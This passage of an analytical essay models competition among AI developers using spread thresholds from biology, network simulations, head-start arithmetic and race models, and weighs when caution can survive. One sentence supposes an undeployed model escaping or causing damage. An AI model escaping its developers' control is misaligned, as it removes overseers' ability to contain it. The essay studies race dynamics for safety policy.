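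Local competition helps caution most when the risk is 0.8. In a well-mixed population of 100 developers, imitation began to favor caution only once about 40 had adopted it. If developers compete locally, a cluster of cautious developers can expand from one corner while the rest of the population remains unsafe. The cluster needs a local majority, which is much easier to assemble than 40% of an industry.

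At 0.7, however, local competition makes caution less secure. A well-mixed population that was 95% cautious would stay cautious, because it would be above the 82% threshold. But if the unsafe 5% all worked in one region, they would hold a majority there. Competition would happen at the region's edge, and that edge would move outwards until they had taken over the whole population.

The one-half rule is exact only for equations of this form. In *Spatial gene drives and pushed genetic waves*, Tanaka, Stone and Nelson (2017) use a fuller model of gene drives, in which the front reverses when carriers lose more than 69.7% of their fitness, where the threshold is about 57%. A strategy with a threshold close to one half could therefore spread or retreat, depending on details that nobody is likely to know for AI companies.

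### Why small clusters collapse

Even with a threshold below one half, a cluster spreads only if it is large enough. Tanaka and colleagues simulated two releases of a gene with a threshold of about 28%. In both, the gene's share was 50% at the centre, but one release was twice as wide as the other. The gene took over the whole population in the wider release. It died out in the narrower one because carriers spread into the surroundings faster than they could increase.

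The centre of a cluster also has to be well above the threshold. In one dimension, a cluster balanced exactly between growth and collapse has a peak share of 27% if the threshold is 18%, and 73% if the threshold is 43%. (A larger cluster could grow with a lower peak, so long as it exceeded the threshold.)

In two dimensions, the edge of a cluster curves, so actors just inside it have more neighbours outside the cluster than inside. This slows the cluster's advance by about D/R, where R is its radius. A cluster therefore shrinks if its radius is below a critical value, which is D divided by the speed of a straight front. In the AI illustration, a straight front moves a fifth as fast at a 43% threshold as at 18%, so the critical radius is very roughly five times as large. As the threshold approaches one half, the critical radius grows without limit.

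Field biologists have tested this on mosquitoes. *Wolbachia* is a bacterium that makes the mosquito *Aedes aegypti* less able to transmit dengue fever. Infected mothers pass it to their offspring, and when uninfected females mate with infected males, their eggs don't hatch. The infection also lowers its carriers' fertility. *Deploying dengue-suppressing Wolbachia* (Turelli and Barton, 2017) explains that the infection therefore spreads when common and tends to disappear when rare.

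In early 2013 a control programme released mosquitoes infected with Wolbachia bacteria in three parts of Cairns, a city in northern Australia, covering 0.97, 0.52 and 0.11 square kilometres. The share of mosquitoes that must carry the infection for it to spread was estimated at between 20% and 35%. *Local introduction and heterogeneous spatial spread of dengue-suppressing Wolbachia* (Schmidt, Barton and colleagues, 2017) tracks the infection over two years. It took hold quickly in all three areas, then spread outwards from the two larger ones at 100 to 200 metres a year. In the smallest, the area where at least half the mosquitoes carried it shrank by 44% from its peak.

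The likely cause, described in *The spread of Wolbachia through mosquito populations*, is that uninfected mosquitoes flew in from outside and eventually swamped the patch. The smaller a patch is, the larger the proportion of its mosquitoes that come from outside. There was only one small patch, so the collapse might have had another cause, and Schmidt and colleagues say a rigorous test would need several more. The formula also matches the speed of spread only roughly. It predicts about 20 metres per mosquito generation, whereas simple estimates from maps of the infection range from 9 to 17. Longer generations or a higher threshold would account for the gap.

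Schmidt and colleagues add that occasional long flights by mosquitoes do not speed up this kind of spread, because an infection that arrives somewhere new in small numbers dies out. If caution has a threshold too, twenty cautious start-ups in twenty different markets could all fail, even though twenty in one market would have survived. Scattering them would be better if the strategy succeeded at any density, because each start-up could then spread it from its own market.

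### Networks with a few central firms

On a line or a map, everyone has a similar number of neighbours, but companies vary much more in how many they have. Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*, ran Han and colleagues' race model on several kinds of network. Each developer starts out safe or unsafe at random. It races against every developer it is linked to, adds up its payoffs, and occasionally compares its total with a randomly chosen neighbour's. The larger the neighbour's lead, the more likely the developer is to copy it.

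The first network was a square lattice of 1,024 developers with four neighbours each. The results were almost the same as in a well-mixed population of 100. A little safe development appeared just below the setback risk at which caution becomes risk-dominant. Giving each developer eight neighbours made no important difference.

The starting point probably explains most of this result, so it isn't strong evidence that clusters don't matter. If developers pick a strategy at random, about half of them are cautious in every part of the population. Caution then wins in a well-mixed population if its threshold is below one half. On a lattice, the fronts between clusters move in its favour under the same condition. Local competition should matter when cautious developers begin as a compact minority, but the simulations didn't start that way.

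The results were very different on *scale-free* networks, where most developers have few links and a few hubs have many. Cimpeanu and colleagues used networks of 1,000 developers with an average of four links each. When the prize was near, safe development survived over a much wider range of setback risks than on a lattice, including much of the dilemma zone, where imitation normally favours haste. The effect was stronger when a developer's neighbours also tended to be linked to each other. It faded at the lower risks in the zone, so they still think regulation would be needed there.

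A hub with 50 rivals shows how this can happen. With a setback risk of 0.5 and a speed advantage of 1.5, q is 0.75. Measured in units of the prize per round, an unsafe hub surrounded by safe rivals earns 50 × 0.75 = 37.5, far more than any of them, so they copy it. Once they are all unsafe, the hub's income falls to 18.75, whereas a safe hub whose rivals have copied it earns 25. Hubs that compare themselves with each other therefore come to favour safety.

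A safe hub can also convert small firms when only a few of its rivals are safe. A firm with two links earns at most 1.5 by being unsafe. The hub earns 0.5 from each safe rival, so with four safe rivals out of 50 it earns more in total than the small firm, which then tends to copy it. In a well-mixed population, no share of cautious developers would have been enough to convert the others at this setback risk.

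Cimpeanu and colleagues also fixed some developers as permanently safe, starting with the hubs, which had the most links. When the prize was near and the risk of a setback was 0.5, unsafe development dropped sharply as the hubs were made safe, and fixing less connected developers as well brought little further improvement. When the prize was distant and the risk was 0.3, hubs favored unsafe development when left alone, but making only the largest hub permanently safe, one developer in a thousand, converted the entire population to safe development in most runs. In a well-mixed population, fixing 10% of developers as safe had very little effect on the others.

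This suggests that a campaigner or regulator with limited time should concentrate on the few firms that compete with the most others, but the advice depends on the simulations' assumption that a developer with 50 links can win 50 prizes. When Cimpeanu and colleagues divided each developer's total by its number of links, the advantage of scale-free networks almost disappeared. The safe hub with four safe rivals would then average 0.04 per contest, and no other developer would copy it.

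Some real companies resemble the hub with 50 prizes. A firm that sells AI to hospitals, banks, schools and armies faces different rivals in each market and earns a separate income from each, so other firms might well copy its testing methods along with everything else it does. But a chatbot company with 50 competitors for the same subscribers earns nothing extra from having more rivals. I expect frontier developers are somewhere between the two, and probably closer to the chatbot company when they compete for a single technical lead.

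Uneven networks do not favour caution as such either. *Experimental evidence that metapopulation structure can accelerate adaptive evolution* reports that when microbes moved back and forth between a central hub and outlying populations, natural selection could become more effective than in a well-mixed network. Rare beneficial mutants were less likely to disappear by chance when they reached a new population. Such a structure helps whichever variant has the advantage. In *Metapopulation heterogeneities in host mobility, productivity, and immunocompetency always increase virulence*, differences between host populations favour more infectious and more harmful pathogens, which correspond to expansionist developers. A central AI firm that profits from cutting corners could spread that practice as efficiently as a careful firm spreads testing.

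### Viruses, yeast and toads

Experiments with living populations don't depend on payoffs chosen by a modeller, as these models do. In 2006 the biologist Benjamin Kerr and three colleagues published one such experiment, on restraint, in *Nature*. They grew the bacterium *E. coli* in many small wells on laboratory plates, together with T4, a virus that infects and kills it. The virus evolved two strategies, which the researchers called rapacious and prudent. Rapacious viruses displaced prudent ones in wells that contained both, but prudent viruses produced more offspring when they had a well to themselves.

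Bacteria and viruses could move only between neighbouring wells in one treatment, and between any two wells on the plates in the other. Prudent viruses came to dominate under local migration and rapacious ones under unrestricted migration, so the pattern of movement alone determined which type dominated.

*Social Bacteriophages* explains that rapacious viruses outcompete prudent ones within a group, but a group full of rapacious viruses uses up its bacteria and loses out to groups of prudent ones. Local migration keeps relatives together, so rapacious viruses suffer most of the damage they cause. With unrestricted migration, they can reach fresh bacteria anywhere before their own run out.

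Expansion into empty territory can also favour cooperation. Some yeast cells make an enzyme that breaks down sucrose outside the cell, and most of the resulting sugar drifts to their neighbours. Defectors eat the sugar without making the enzyme. Datta, Korolev and colleagues (2013), in *Range expansion promotes cooperation in an experimental microbial metapopulation*, let mixtures of the two spread through a chain of connected populations. Cooperators became more common at the front of the expansion and could outrun a wave of defectors invading from behind.

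Cooperators don't always escape defectors. Using a mathematical model, Korolev (2013) found in *The Fate of Cooperation During Range Expansions* that if cooperators fail to separate from defectors, the defectors can spread much faster than they would alone. An expansionist AI company might similarly benefit from a careful one that publishes its safety research or persuades the public to trust AI products.

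The cane toad is a less encouraging example. Officials introduced it to north-eastern Australia in 1935 to control insect pests. *Constructing an Invasion Machine* (Hudson, McCurry and colleagues, 2016) reports that the toads at first advanced by no more than about 15 km a year, but 80 years later were advancing by 55 to 60 km a year. Toads in long-settled areas move less than 10 metres a night on average, while those at the front move more than 200. Their offspring inherit this difference, which appears even when biologists raise them under identical conditions.

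In 2006, Ben Phillips and colleagues proposed longer legs as an explanation for the increasing speed of cane toads. They measured 552 toads over ten months at a site as the invasion front passed through, and found that toads with longer legs for their size arrived earlier, although the correlation was modest (−0.34). But Hudson and colleagues later found that toads from the front had shorter hind legs than toads from the area where the invasion began, with one of the main leg bones 12.5% shorter. According to *It is lonely at the front*, relative leg length fell during most of the invasion and then rose again near the front. The increase in speed is not in doubt. *Increased rates of dispersal of free-ranging cane toads* compared Australian toads with the fairly sedentary toads in the species' native range, and confirmed that toads at the front had become faster, rather than those behind having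 slowed down.

Cane toads at an invasion front can get faster over generations because the fastest toads reach the edge first and breed with each other, and their offspring start from further ahead. Hudson and colleagues call this *spatial sorting* and note that it works regardless of the consequences for fitness. Toads at the front often have arthritis of the spine. The Conversation's *Why cane toads give us small hope for climate change* reports that mobility drops rapidly once the front has passed, so the advantage is also temporary.

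Two differences explain why these results differ. The first is whether a population can move into unoccupied territory. Kerr's rapacious viruses could ruin their own surroundings and had little chance of escaping when migration was local, whereas the toads always had empty country ahead of them. The second is what makes a population expand. A group of yeast cooperators feeds itself better than a group of defectors, so cooperative groups also spread faster. The toads' speed comes from individual movement, so a toad that held back would end up behind the front.

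A cautious AI developer gives up speed by definition, so the yeast are a poor model for it unless caution somehow helps a group of companies grow. The toads are a better model for new markets, where the first company to arrive has no competitors and a company that tests for six months arrives second. The viruses under local migration are a better model for established markets, where a reckless supplier still has to deal with the customers it has harmed. AI companies will face both kinds of market over the next few years. A shift from new markets to established ones would favour cautious companies, provided they survive until then.

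### What distance could mean for AI developers

For AI companies, distance has to mean whatever keeps two developers from competing. Cimpeanu and colleagues note that many firms compete in several markets and others in only a few. A company that supplies diagnostic software to hospitals, where buyers want evidence of testing, may never lose a contract to a company that makes video games. National rules can also separate developers, as can supply chains, for example when a bank buys only from vendors whose own suppliers have passed an audit.

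Cimpeanu and colleagues assume that developers copy the same firms they compete with, but a company can easily copy a successful firm on another continent that it doesn't compete with. Local competition combined with worldwide imitation would suit cautious developers quite well. At a setback risk of 0.6, members of a sheltered cautious cluster average 0.5 and members of an unsafe cluster 0.3, so a firm comparing the two from outside would copy the cautious ones. Worldwide competition combined with local imitation would not help cautious developers, because a cluster of companies that copy one another would still face the same unsafe rivals as everybody else.

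A law shelters cautious developers only if it also covers their less cautious competitors. Suppose a country requires six months of testing from developers based there but lets anyone sell to its citizens. Domestic developers then have to be cautious while their foreign competitors don't. If the country instead requires testing of every model sold there, all companies in that market face the same delay. They can still skip the tests for models they sell only in other countries, and enough income from those sales could pay for better products that eventually win the sheltered market too.

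How watertight such a law must be depends on whether haste has a threshold, a share of developers who must adopt it before it can spread. Tanaka and colleagues simulated strips of insecticide that harmed only the carriers of a gene drive. A gene without a threshold always got through, because the few carriers that crossed the strip were enough to start a new wave. The same strip stopped a gene with a threshold of about 15% from spreading, although some carriers crossed it. In two dimensions, a barrier with a gap let through a gene without a threshold but held back one with a threshold of about 39%, as long as the gap was no wider than about the width of the advancing front.

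In near-prize races with s = 1.5, haste can spread however few developers start with it if the setback risk is below 0.67. One exempt company or unregulated cloud service could then undo the rules of a whole jurisdiction. Between 0.67 and 0.78, haste still has the advantage at an open boundary, but it must first reach a minimum local share of developers, which is 18% at a risk of 0.7. In this range, a law with gaps could hold if the gaps stay small and separate.

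Spread also depends on the size of the neighbouring population. In the mosquito models, the infection slows or stops when it reaches a more densely populated area, because more mosquitoes leave that area than enter it. A small country with strict testing rules may likewise receive far more products, staff and ideas from a large permissive market than it sends there. It could keep its own market cautious without affecting its neighbour.

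Much less distance of any kind separates frontier AI developers. A company can offer a model over the internet to most of the world as soon as it is ready. The leading developers compete for the same researchers and chips, and investors can move money from a slow company to a fast one in another country. With so little clustering, the relevant figures are those in the first column of the table above, or the still higher shares for races among several developers.

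A cautious developer that supplies hospitals is safe from frontier developers only as long as they can't or don't want to enter its market. If one of them gained lasting control over the economy or over governments, having separate customers and a separate regulator would no longer protect the supplier. Serving a separate market therefore helps most with survival in the weaker senses of staying in business and keeping a share of some market, and least with influencing the most powerful systems.

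## Head starts, finish lines and the number of rivals

Frontier developers have little protection from competition with one another, but a cautious one may start ahead. A *head start* is the time by which one actor leads another, and the leader can use that time to proceed more cautiously.

Suppose a cautious company grows at a continuous rate g_c. An expansionist rival starts from the same size a time T later and grows at a faster rate g_e. Counting from the day it starts, the rival draws level after

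g_c T/(g_e − g_c).

Suppose the cautious company grows at a rate of 1.0 a year and its rival at 1.1, so both roughly triple in size annually, and the cautious company has a six-month head start. It is 65% larger when its rival starts. The rival draws level after five years and is 65% larger after ten. At a rate of 1.5, the rival would draw level in one year, and at 1.01 it would need fifty.

A rival that keeps growing faster will eventually overtake any leader, so a cautious company stays in front only if something settles the contest first, such as a decisive breakthrough or customers who commit to one supplier for good. With two years to go, a leader with a six-month head start can grow 20% more slowly than its rival and still finish level. With ten years to go, it can grow only 5% more slowly. In Han and colleagues' race, caution was harder to sustain when the prize was near, but the developers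 there started level, whereas a near finish helps protect a cautious developer that is already ahead.

A cautious company's lead ends sooner if whichever company is behind copies the other, by hiring its staff or studying its products. If copying alone would close nearly two-thirds of a gap in a year, then dy/dt = −0.1 − y, where y is the logarithm of the cautious company's size divided by its rival's, and the rival draws level in 1.8 years instead of five. The rival then pulls ahead, but the cautious company can now copy too. The gap stops growing when the rival is about 10% larger, because the cautious company then learns as fast as it loses ground, which leaves it with nearly half the market.

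If growth accelerates with size, the head start can matter more than the difference in speed. Suppose each company's growth rate is proportional to its size, but the expansionist company still grows 10% faster than a cautious one of equal size. The cautious company is 65% larger when its rival starts, so it grows at a rate of 1.65 a year against the rival's 1.1. Its lead widens and the rival never catches up. AI development might accelerate like this as AI takes over more of the research. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models an 18-month advance whose second half takes only three months, so a lab three months ahead finishes when its rival is halfway. An expansionist company with the head start would benefit just as much, which gives everyone a reason to hurry before the acceleration begins.

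### Spending a lead on safety

These examples hold growth rates fixed, but a leader with a rival close behind may drop its precautions to stay in front. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early model of that choice, which economists still cite. In the model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and μ and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster, which leaves every team with a payoff of 0. A working AI is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to every other team, where e is the *enmity* between teams. At an enmity of 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

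Suppose everyone knows everyone's capability, and the leader is ahead by Δ. To win, the second team would have to be less safe than the leader by at least Δ. Its payoff would then be about s − Δ, compared with (1 − e)s if it let the leader win. It gives up once Δ is at least es, so the leader can choose a safety level of

s = Δ/e

and still win. With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 1, the leader takes 30% of full precautions. If enmity fell to 0.3, the same lead would pay for complete safety. A leader in this model is exactly as careful as its lead allows, and a careful team that lacks the lead never wins.

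When nobody knows any team's capability, including their own, all teams choose the same safety level, μ/(en) or 1, whichever is smaller. A team that cuts its safety slightly becomes more likely to win, but it bears the extra risk of causing a disaster only if it wins, which happens one time in n. That deterrent weakens as the number of rivals grows. The probabilities of disaster below are for μ = 2 and enmity e = 1.

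| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| every team's capability | 42% | 67% |

Adding teams nearly always raises the danger. The exception is when teams know only their own capability and capability matters much more than risk-taking. For example, with μ = 5 and an enmity of 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the probability of disaster from 3% to 1.3%, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team seldom beats four others.

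In the table, teams are safest when they know the least. Armstrong and colleagues describe this as an information hazard, but the result depends on each team choosing its safety level once, with no chance to change it. A team that learns how strong its rivals are can use the knowledge only to decide how much safety to give up. It can't respond to a rival slowing down by slowing down too.

### Racing for a prize with negative value

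A company may keep racing even if it expects winning to leave the winner worse off. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, model firms that compete to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that match or exceed people at a wide range of mental work. Each firm divides limited resources between speed, which improves its chance of being first, and safety, which lowers the risk of disaster. If the same total resources are split among more firms, the firms devote a larger share to speed, and the risk of disaster rises.

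In the model, a firm expects to gain from achieving AGI only when the number of firms is below a critical level. Above that level, firms still race, although each expects achieving AGI to leave it worse off than if nobody had. To see why, suppose a working AGI is worth 100 to the winner and nothing to the others, every firm loses 150 in a disaster, and the two outcomes are equally likely. The winner can expect 50 − 75 = −25, and every loser −75. All of them would be better off at 0, with no AGI built, but if somebody is going to build it, winning is 50 better than losing. In an account from the Harris School of Public Policy (2026), Dziuda explains that a disaster would hit firms whether or not they took part, so "they may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins".

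Additional resources always bring AGI sooner, but their effect on safety depends on the critical number. In an industry with few firms, they can make AGI safer because each firm can put more into both safety and speed, but in a crowded one they raise the risk. A limit on computing power could therefore raise the risk if only two or three developers remained. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues conclude that mergers, or a cautious public project that enters the race, could help in some circumstances.

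They also find that a firm can sometimes slow its rivals by credibly committing to go slower and invest more in safety. The illustration shows one way this could work. If a rival's system had a 20% chance of disaster instead of 50%, a firm's expected loss from being beaten by that rival would fall from 75 to 30. The advantage of winning would shrink from 50 to 5, and a firm that had to spend more than 5 to win would stop trying. The commitment must be credible because a firm whose rivals have slowed down has a new opportunity to win by speeding up.

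In *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025), the danger appears as soon as there are two competitors, but adding more makes the players less reckless. They compete through an unsafe activity that threatens all of them if it passes some unknown level. Everyone ends up at the same level of activity, and only the most reckless player determines which levels can last. In the AGI model, which Polborn co-wrote, more firms mean more risk. The results differ because firms in the AGI model divide a limited budget between safety and speed, while in the earlier model a single activity is both the way to win and the source of danger.

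### When waiting gives no protection

Tan takes the same logic further in a contest between two players who can each deploy first. Call the value of the prize V, the cost of deploying I, the loss from a disaster D and the probability that the system is safe π. If the winner takes everything, a player would rather deploy than let its rival do so once V exceeds

I/π.

But deployment has a positive expected payoff only if V exceeds

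(I + (1 − π)D)/π.

With an even chance of safety, a cost of 10 and a disaster loss of 150, these thresholds are 20 and 170. Tan calls the range between them the "suicide region" because players in that range deploy even though they expect to lose by doing so. If the disaster loss were 1,500, the upper threshold would rise to 1,520 and the lower one would stay at 20.

If the disaster ruined only the player that deployed, a player would hold back until the prize was worth 170. Tan's formula for a nuclear standoff gives the same figure, because a state that doesn't strike first can expect to survive. In the AGI race, waiting doesn't protect a player from a disaster caused by a rival.

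The shared loss cancels out completely only if both systems are equally safe. When a player believes its own system is safer, the advantage of going first grows by D(π_self − π_rival), which Tan calls the "saviour premium". With a disaster loss D of 150 and safety probabilities π of 50% and 30%, the premium is 30. Those who fear a disaster most then have the strongest reason to hurry, provided they trust their own systems more than their rivals'. Tan cites the heads of several leading AI companies as examples of this reasoning. Conversely, a developer that believes its rival's system is safer has a reason to let the rival win, and that reason grows with the size of the possible disaster. But this requires developers to agree on whose system is safer, and each has an obvious motive to believe its own is.

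### Pausing while a rival catches up

The firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model can slow down or pause while safety knowledge catches up, whereas Tan's players can only deploy or wait. A firm's capability advances at rate 1 at full speed, and safety knowledge advances at a slower rate, g. A firm's profit grows at rate α as its own capability rises and shrinks at rate β as its rival's capability rises, with α larger than β. The *hazard* is the rate at which a disaster can arrive once the leading firm's capability is ahead of safety knowledge.

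If the hazard is constant, lasting restraint is an equilibrium when the hazard is at least (1 − g)(α − β), and permanent racing is an equilibrium when the hazard is at most (1 − g)α.

The factor 1 − g is the speed a firm gives up by keeping pace with safety knowledge instead of racing. If both firms slow down, each loses (1 − g)(α − β) of profit growth, and they accept that loss only if the hazard they avoid is at least as large. A firm that slows down alone loses (1 − g)α. With α = 2, β = 1 and g = ½, the cutoff is 0.5 when both firms slow down and 1 when only one does.

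Between the cutoffs, a leader's best choice depends on what it expects its rival to do. Fudenberg and Koh work through a case with these parameters and a hazard that rises with distance from safety knowledge but is equivalent to a constant 0.9. One firm starts slightly ahead. If it slows down until its rival catches up, and the rival never stops racing, the leader earns only 1.5% less than if it had raced throughout. If the rival also slows down once they are level, both firms stay safe permanently and are better off than if they had raced.

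A leader that pauses loses its head start, because the follower keeps racing until it draws level. (Fernández Domingos and Han's experiment likewise linked falling behind to unsafe choices.) The leader accepts this loss only if its system is not too far ahead of safety knowledge. That system remains dangerous during a pause, so if safety knowledge is far behind, the leader would lose growth and still face a long period of danger, and it does better to keep racing. The opportunity for restraint can therefore pass, even if both firms would have paused earlier. Faster safety research and more patient firms make restraint easier to sustain.

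Now suppose a firm's progress becomes visible only when it deploys a model, after a fixed lag. The firm can then race in secret and keep the resulting lead even if its rival starts racing once it finds out. Fudenberg and Koh's condition implies that, with the parameters above, a discount rate of 3 and a constant hazard of 0.6, restraint fails if a firm can secretly raise its profit more than 9% above what it would earn by keeping pace. The limit is 30% at a hazard of 0.75 and 84% at 0.9. At a hazard of 1 or more, restraint can last however long the lag.

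Fudenberg and Koh suggest that embedding outside evaluators, such as the research organisation METR, in the companies could shorten the lag. But their version with secrecy assumes that an AI model poses no danger until its developer deploys it. If an undeployed model could escape or cause damage, a secret race would be dangerous before anyone discovered it, and a firm racing in secret would have more reason to hold back.

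The ability to restart also matters. In *Racing to Ruin*, an earlier model by Fudenberg and Koh (2026), a firm that stops can never resume, and only further development is dangerous, not the technology that already exists. If each firm sees at once when the other stops, competing firms develop the technology further than a single firm would, but only up to a limit. Neither goes past the point at which it would stop if its rival's technology stood still, because each knows that the other would see it stop and follow. In one example, firms that always split the market equally stop when the hazard reaches 0.3. If market shares depend on who has the better technology, the firms may continue until it reaches 0.8.

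If news of a stop travels too slowly, this protection disappears. The firm that stops falls behind, and the danger continues until its rival finds out. Below a critical speed of detection, there is an equilibrium in which both firms race forever and a disaster is certain. If each firm thinks the other will probably never stop, whatever happens, every equilibrium ends in disaster. At intermediate levels of trust, faster detection can even do harm, because it gives each firm more reason to wait for proof that the other has stopped before stopping itself.

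Fudenberg and Koh find information about rivals mostly helpful, whereas Armstrong and colleagues find it harmful. The two results concern different uses of that information. A firm may cut its precautions if it learns that a rival is close behind, but it can also slow down if it learns that the rival has done so. An outside evaluator's report on an undeployed model could reveal both facts at once. I expect such a report to encourage restraint only where firms can still change course after reading it.

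### What caution costs one lab among three

Gan's model gives rough estimates of several of these effects. It covers the period from when AI can automate machine-learning engineering to when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab devotes 5% of its computing power to safety, chooses a constant share for capabilities research, and uses the rest to serve customers. A disaster at any lab destroys what every lab has at stake. Three racing labs each put half their computing power into capabilities research and finish in 18 months, with a 75% probability of catastrophe. If they instead followed a common rule chosen to maximise their joint payoff, the period would last 69 months and the probability would fall to 6%.

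These figures describe a scenario. The 18 months and the 75% come from the AI Futures Project, a group that publishes AI scenarios, and Gan assumed that racing labs would put half their computing power into research. He then calculated how much they must gain from finishing early to make that choice. By his calculation, a year's head start multiplies a lab's odds of winning the main commercial prize by 2.5 against each rival. Against two evenly matched rivals, that raises its chance from 33% to 55%, so a lead helps but doesn't guarantee winning.

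The same formulas show what happens to a lab that slows down alone. The probabilities of catastrophe below are Gan's, and the finishing times and chances of winning follow from his equations once the rivals' responses are included.

| Research share of the cautious lab | It finishes after | Its rivals finish after | Its chance of the prize | Catastrophe if it slows alone | Catastrophe if all three do |
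|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (racing) | 18 months | 18 months | 33% | 75% | 75% |
| 10% | 28 months | 18 months | 19% | 68% | 52% |
| 5% | 33 months | 19 months | 14% | 65% | 40% |
| 0.06% (the common rule) | 69 months | 20 months | 1% | 57% | 6% |

A moderately cautious lab can still compete. A lab that cuts its research share by four-fifths finishes ten months late and keeps more than half of its original chance of winning. With a head start of about ten months, it could make the same cut and finish roughly level with its rivals. But a lab that adopts the common rule by itself gives up almost the whole prize and achieves only 27% of the risk reduction the rule would bring if it bound everyone.

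Two assumptions make this look easier than it may be. Gan assumes that every lab's computing power doubles every six months regardless of how it performs, which is why a slow lab loses so little ground. If investors moved their money to faster labs, the slow lab's computing power would grow more slowly, and its disadvantage would compound as in the overtaking formula. Gan also assumes that every lab that loses the prize still has a business of some value. In a strict winner-takes-all contest, a 19% chance of the prize would mean an 81% chance of ending with nothing. On the other hand, the model leaves out revenue during the race, and a lab that does less research has more computing power to sell to customers.

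Close to an even race between three labs, Gan finds that rivals slow down a little in response if the prize is worth more than three times what each lab keeps anyway, and speed up if it is worth less. The number of labs matters more. With two labs the probability of catastrophe is 53%, with three 75%, and with four or five 81%. These figures are for an industry whose total danger stays constant for a given research share, so each additional lab bears a smaller part of the danger it creates. If each lab instead adds a fixed amount of danger, individual labs may do less research as others join, but the total danger still rises in the cases Gan calculated.

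Most of the pressure comes from the contest for the prize. If finishing early gave no advantage in winning it, the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 12%, even though each lab would still ignore most of the harm its speed does to the others. The White House accord of September 2026 sets no limit on speed, so in the model it leaves this pressure in place. The result depends on how dangerous the technology is. Averaged over the order in which Gan removes the two causes, the contest accounts for 65% of the gap between racing and a common rule in the main case, but 44% when he starts from a 25% probability of catastrophe. His method also stops working if the period lasts less than about 13 months, because no value for the advantage of finishing early makes labs choose the assumed research share.

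If every lab immediately published its findings about capabilities, the others could copy them and nobody could get ahead. Each lab's research would move all of them forward together. Each would then bear the full danger of its own speed, and in Gan's model they slow to the same pace as under a common rule. Copying removes the other labs' reason to race, as well as the cautious leader's lead that it removed in the earlier growth example. In practice, though, labs publish with delays and keep some research private. Published findings would also reach rivals abroad that had not agreed to publish theirs.

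### How much danger one developer can remove

In Han and colleagues' basic model, a disaster ruins only the reckless developer that causes it. This can give careful developers an advantage, which they lose when a disaster harms everyone. The models with a shared disaster reach very different conclusions, mainly because they differ on how much of the danger a developer removes by slowing down.

| Model | Who suffers from a disaster | Danger that one developer can remove by slowing down |
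|---|---|---|
| Han and colleagues' basic race | the developer that took the risk | all of its own |
| Armstrong and colleagues | everyone | all of it if it still wins, otherwise none |
| Tan | both players | none, because the rival deploys anyway |
| Gan, three level labs | every lab | at most its own third, before rivals respond |
| Fudenberg and Koh | both firms | all new danger, for as long as it leads |

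A clear leader therefore has less selfish reason to be careful as rivals catch up. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm that is level with its rival removes no danger by pausing unless the rival pauses too. When three or four developers are close together, as in Gan's scenario, one of them is less likely to have a lead large enough to give it control over the danger.

The extent of the disaster also determines whether a developer can learn by waiting. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, find that a first-mover advantage can lead firms to deploy too early, especially if their technologies are similar. But firms may also wait too long in order to learn from their rivals' experiments. A company that waits while a competitor releases a faulty medical model can study the failure and release a better model, but only if the failure doesn't put the waiting company out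 of business too. Tan argues that even a limited disaster would not slow the race to AGI, because the winner would still take everything afterwards. That argument is much weaker in markets where several suppliers can coexist, and a company that enters such a market second may find that customers have learned to ask about testing.

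## Caution that depends on what rivals do

Some developers would slow down if their rivals did too. In January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. He answered "I think so", as Fudenberg and Koh recount. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said he would also prefer that, but that an enforceable agreement was very hard to get. By July, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had signed a petition for an international framework to slow development, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

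A company whose caution depends on what its rivals do needs a rule for responding to them. The simplest rule in the race models is conditional safety, in which the company starts by acting safely and then copies its rival's last choice.

### The cost of one exploited round

A conditionally safe developer stays safe throughout against a safe rival, but loses the first round to one that always skips safety. With the payoffs that Han and colleagues usually use, it earns 0.6 in that round while the rival earns 2.4. From the second round on, both skip safety and earn 2 each. The conditionally safe developer could have earned 2 in the first round by skipping safety, so it gives up 1.4 by starting safe and ends up half a step behind its rival.

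When the prize is near, that half step is enough to lose the race. If the prize is 10,000, playing safe for one round forfeits half of it, or 5,000, before allowing for setbacks. Imitation therefore favours conditional safety over haste only when the setback risk is above 0.78, the same threshold as for unconditional safety.

In a race of a million rounds, a loss of 1.4 hardly matters. At a setback risk of 0.6, two conditionally safe developers earn 1 each per round, while developers in any pair that includes an unsafe one average about 0.8 each. The 0.8 figure again includes the setback risk from copying an unsafe rival, which Han and colleagues leave out. A conditionally safe developer therefore gains when it meets another of its kind and loses almost nothing otherwise. Once the setback risk is above 0.5, conditional safety can spread from a tiny share of the population. At a risk of 0.6,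 unconditional safety can't spread until 83% of developers have adopted it.

Copying an unsafe rival protects a developer more than it deters the rival. It lowers the rival's income from 2.4 to 2, which is still twice what each of two safe developers earns. Fernández Domingos and Han point out that this makes each round a "deadlock" game rather than a prisoner's dilemma. An unsafe newcomer does better than unconditionally safe rivals when the setback risk is below 0.58, and better than conditionally safe ones when it is below 0.5. The prospect of being copied therefore keeps the newcomer out only when the risk is between 0.5 and 0.58.

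Detection changes which kind of safety does better. When the prize is distant, imitation favours each kind over haste if the risk of a setback exceeds the figure listed for it below.

| Chance of exposure per round | Unconditional safety | Conditional safety |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.64 | 0.50 |
| 10% | 0.56 | 0.49 |
| 20% | 0.46 | 0.48 |
| 30% | 0.34 | 0.45 |
| 40% | 0.18 | 0.40 |
| 50% | any risk | 0.33 |

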